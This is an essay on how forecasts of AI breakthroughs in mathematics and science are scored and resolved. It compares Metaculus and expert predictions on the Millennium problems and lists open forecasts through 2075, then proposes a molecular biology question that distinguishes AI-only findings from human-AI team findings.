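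The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |

One result will be weak evidence of which forecaster had the better judgement. A yes would be about twice as likely under Mayland's forecast as under the experts', so it would be only modest evidence in his favour. A yes might also come about because a journal and a prize committee worked quickly, which would not show that Mayland had any special insight into AI.

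### The same event under other rules

Other questions about the Millennium problems come closer to separating direct results from team results. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has a question titled *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, a question on a betting site, requires the AI system to be the principal solver and "not merely a tool".

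| Source | What AI must do | Who must accept the solution | Forecast | Would the Navier–Stokes proof count, once accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Solve or substantially assist | The Clay Institute | 20% by 2030 | Almost certainly |
| Metaculus | Work independently | A peer-reviewed journal | 26.5% before 2030 | Disputable |
| *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* | Be the principal solver | A peer-reviewed journal and mathematicians generally | 39% before 2032 | Probably |

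The Metaculus figure is higher than the panel's, even though its deadline is a year earlier and its condition is stricter. It requires an AI system to solve a problem independently, while "solved or substantially assisted" also covers AI assistance. One likely reason for the higher figure is that a journal can accept a proof years before the Clay Institute does. The groups of forecasters also differ, and only 17 people had answered the Metaculus question by June 2026.

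The forecast is unsteady because so few people contribute to it. Metaculus' median date moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to July 2036 in July 2025, even though models had improved in the meantime. By June 2026, a month after the unit distance disproof, it was December 2035.

"Operating independently" could also cause an argument when the question closes. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a newsletter from Quanta Magazine, attributed the Navier–Stokes proof to "10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction", where "their" refers to OpenAI's mathematicians. People could cite "autonomous" to argue for yes or "under their direction" to argue for no. The betting question avoids this dispute because a principal solver can have help. But it would count a team result as a success for AI, so it can't measure how often AI works alone.

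Some forecasting questions have no date and are only about who will solve a problem first. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is one example on Metaculus. In November 2025, 230 forecasters there gave AI a 38% chance. This format is useful because it removes disagreement about how quickly people will solve the problem. It would be even more useful with separate answers for AI alone, people with AI, and people without it.

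### Which fields surprised people

Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress on particular mathematical problems. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus (2021) for a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down was 2081, and forecasters gave only a 25% chance of one before February 2034. OpenAI claimed such a proof in September 2026. Another group, whose forecasts appear on isinlor's question page, had median dates of 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem. By December 2026, Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had announced a solution to half of the Yang–Mills problem.

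Only 12 and 21 people made these forecasts, and the Clay Institute has not accepted any of the proofs. Larger groups did better. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution by AI before July 2025, and none came. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* did not require AI to be involved, and in January 2025 its 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. That forecast now looks good, if the rules do not require the Clay Institute's approval.

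Mayland's account shows why forecasters might set their dates for AI breakthroughs in mathematics too late. He started from the historical record: people had solved one of the Millennium problems, which had been around for roughly 100 years on average. That record is a sensible starting point for predicting human progress, but a weak guide to AI, because different things are hard for a machine. Mayland recognized this problem and thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

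The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that a drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive trial results within a year. Rentosertib's encouraging phase 2 results appeared in June 2025, about six years after that deadline, largely because trials take so long. The report's 2020 prediction of a major DeepMind breakthrough in structural biology came true with AlphaFold 2, but researchers could check AlphaFold's predicted protein structures without waiting for trials.

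Sam Rodriques, the chief executive of FutureHouse, told Scientific American in October 2025 that the most promising areas for a breakthrough were materials science and diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. He chose them because they have big open problems and an unmet need. Those reasons make a breakthrough desirable, but not easy to find or quick to check. His examples did not include mathematics, where the breakthroughs came first. He may still be right about materials science and these diseases by 2030.

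AI research itself has also moved more slowly than some people expected. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems increasingly speed up their own development. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI was speeding up this research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the group had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025, more than its rate of change. The current speedup is easy to misjudge while companies keep much of their work secret.

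### Forecasts still open

| Deadline or date | Prediction | Forecaster | Direct or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | An autonomous AI team beats human-led research on models, with equal time and computing power | State of AI Report | Direct |
| March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Not specified |
| Mid-2028 | AI can automate research projects that take people months | More than 20 researchers | Not specified |
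| 2028 and beyond | "More significant" discoveries | OpenAI | Either |
| 2030 | A discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Rodriques | Direct |
| December 2035 (median) | AI independently solves a Millennium problem | Metaculus | Direct |
| 2035 to 2075 | AI good enough to win Nobel Prizes | Ross King | Direct |
| 2050 | Discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, made at scale | Kitano | Direct |

The mid-2028 date comes from a September 2026 paper reported by Exame. Its authors call the extrapolations behind the date tentative. Ross King of the University of Cambridge, who helps to organise Kitano's challenge, thinks success is almost certain and told Scientific American that the question is "if it will take 50 years or 10". With a range that wide, his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2075.

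Many sceptics give no date at all. Yolanda Gil expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant if language models keep getting most of the attention. She thinks AI systems also need ways to evaluate and adjust their own reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University considers it hype to say that a machine will make such discoveries without human scientists, because models lack experience of the world. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a long-running Stanford study whose researchers now say scaling is hitting limits. Any of them could be right, but nobody can score their claims without a deadline. A sceptic could fix this by giving, for example, a less than 10% chance of a direct breakthrough in biology by 2032.

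OpenAI's dates deserve less weight because early dates help the company attract investors and staff. OpenAI also partly controls the outcome, since it can put thousands of agents on a promising problem within days. Its forecasts are therefore also partly plans, and March 2028 is best read as a target. The same applies to Rodriques, whose laboratory builds AI scientists.

These forecasts should not all be discounted by a fixed number of years. Hassabis's date was only slightly early, and OpenAI expected discoveries as large as those of 2026 to come later than they did. The greater danger is that OpenAI will announce its own success against a standard that outsiders can't test. "Automated researcher" could mean an agent that runs other people's experiments or one that chooses its own research programme. A good test of the second meaning would be to repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues,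 which gave agents questions from unpublished papers, but let the agents choose the questions.

The prediction for 2027 in Benaich's *State of AI Report* is better because it compares an AI team with people who have the same time and computing power, and requires the AI team to set its own agenda. Benaich invests in AI companies, so he has a stake too, but the report counts only 33 of its 69 graded predictions as hits. Benaich (2026) says in *The State of AI Report 2026* that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement by AI.

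### A question for molecular biology

Existing forecasting questions about laboratory science rarely cover whether a person or an AI had the idea. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. That share is easy to calculate, but it measures commercial success and groups drugs together regardless of how much humans contributed. The following question would separate results AI achieves alone from those it achieves through skilled human teams.

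**Will a direct breakthrough or a team breakthrough come first in molecular biology between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, or will neither happen?** Forecasters give each outcome a probability, and the three must add up to 100%.

1. **Date.** The date that counts is the first public report of the finding. Confirmation may come up to two years later, so a slow journal does not change the answer.
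2. **Novelty.** Nobody had published the finding before. Earlier unpublished work rules it out only if the AI system could have had access to that work.
3. **Truth.** At least two laboratories with no financial link to the developer reproduce the main experiment.
4. **Importance.** An independent referee appoints five specialists with no link to the developer. At least four must agree that the finding has changed what researchers in the area can do or what they choose to study.
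5. **Direct result.** People may name a broad topic, supply materials, carry out the system's instructions, repair equipment and stop dangerous experiments. Once the system has stated its claim, they may test it however they like.
6. **Team result.** The finding depends on an idea, design or analysis from the AI system, but before the system stated its claim, a person did at least one of these things: suggested or rejected a hypothesis, changed an experiment for scientific reasons, chose which lead to follow, or passed ideas between agents.
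7. **Records.** The developer gives the referee a complete log of the prompts and laboratory instructions, and the number of similar projects it started. Without a log, an AI-assisted breakthrough counts as a team result.

Recent cases are too early to qualify, but they show how the rules would work.

| Case | Would it be a breakthrough? | Direct or team? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ART system | Not yet, since nobody knows what it does | Direct, if the log supports Anthropic's account |
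| Robin's suggestion of ripasudil for an eye disease | No, since people have tested it only on cells | Direct, if nobody steered Robin between the two rounds of tests |
| The co-scientist's explanation of how DNA spreads between bacteria | No, since people had already found it | Does not arise |
| Rentosertib | Not until larger trials confirm that it works | Team, since people ran the programme |

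The rule about records will misclassify some direct results as team results when a company keeps its methods secret. That seems better than taking the company's word, and the rule gives developers a reason to keep proper logs.

A harder case is one where a system writes 20 reports and a biologist picks one to test. If the report already contains the claim, then under these rules the biologist is only checking it. If the report says only that a gene looks interesting and the biologist works out what it does, the result comes from a team. The number of reports also matters, because a biologist learns much more about the system from finding one good idea among 20 reports than among 20,000.
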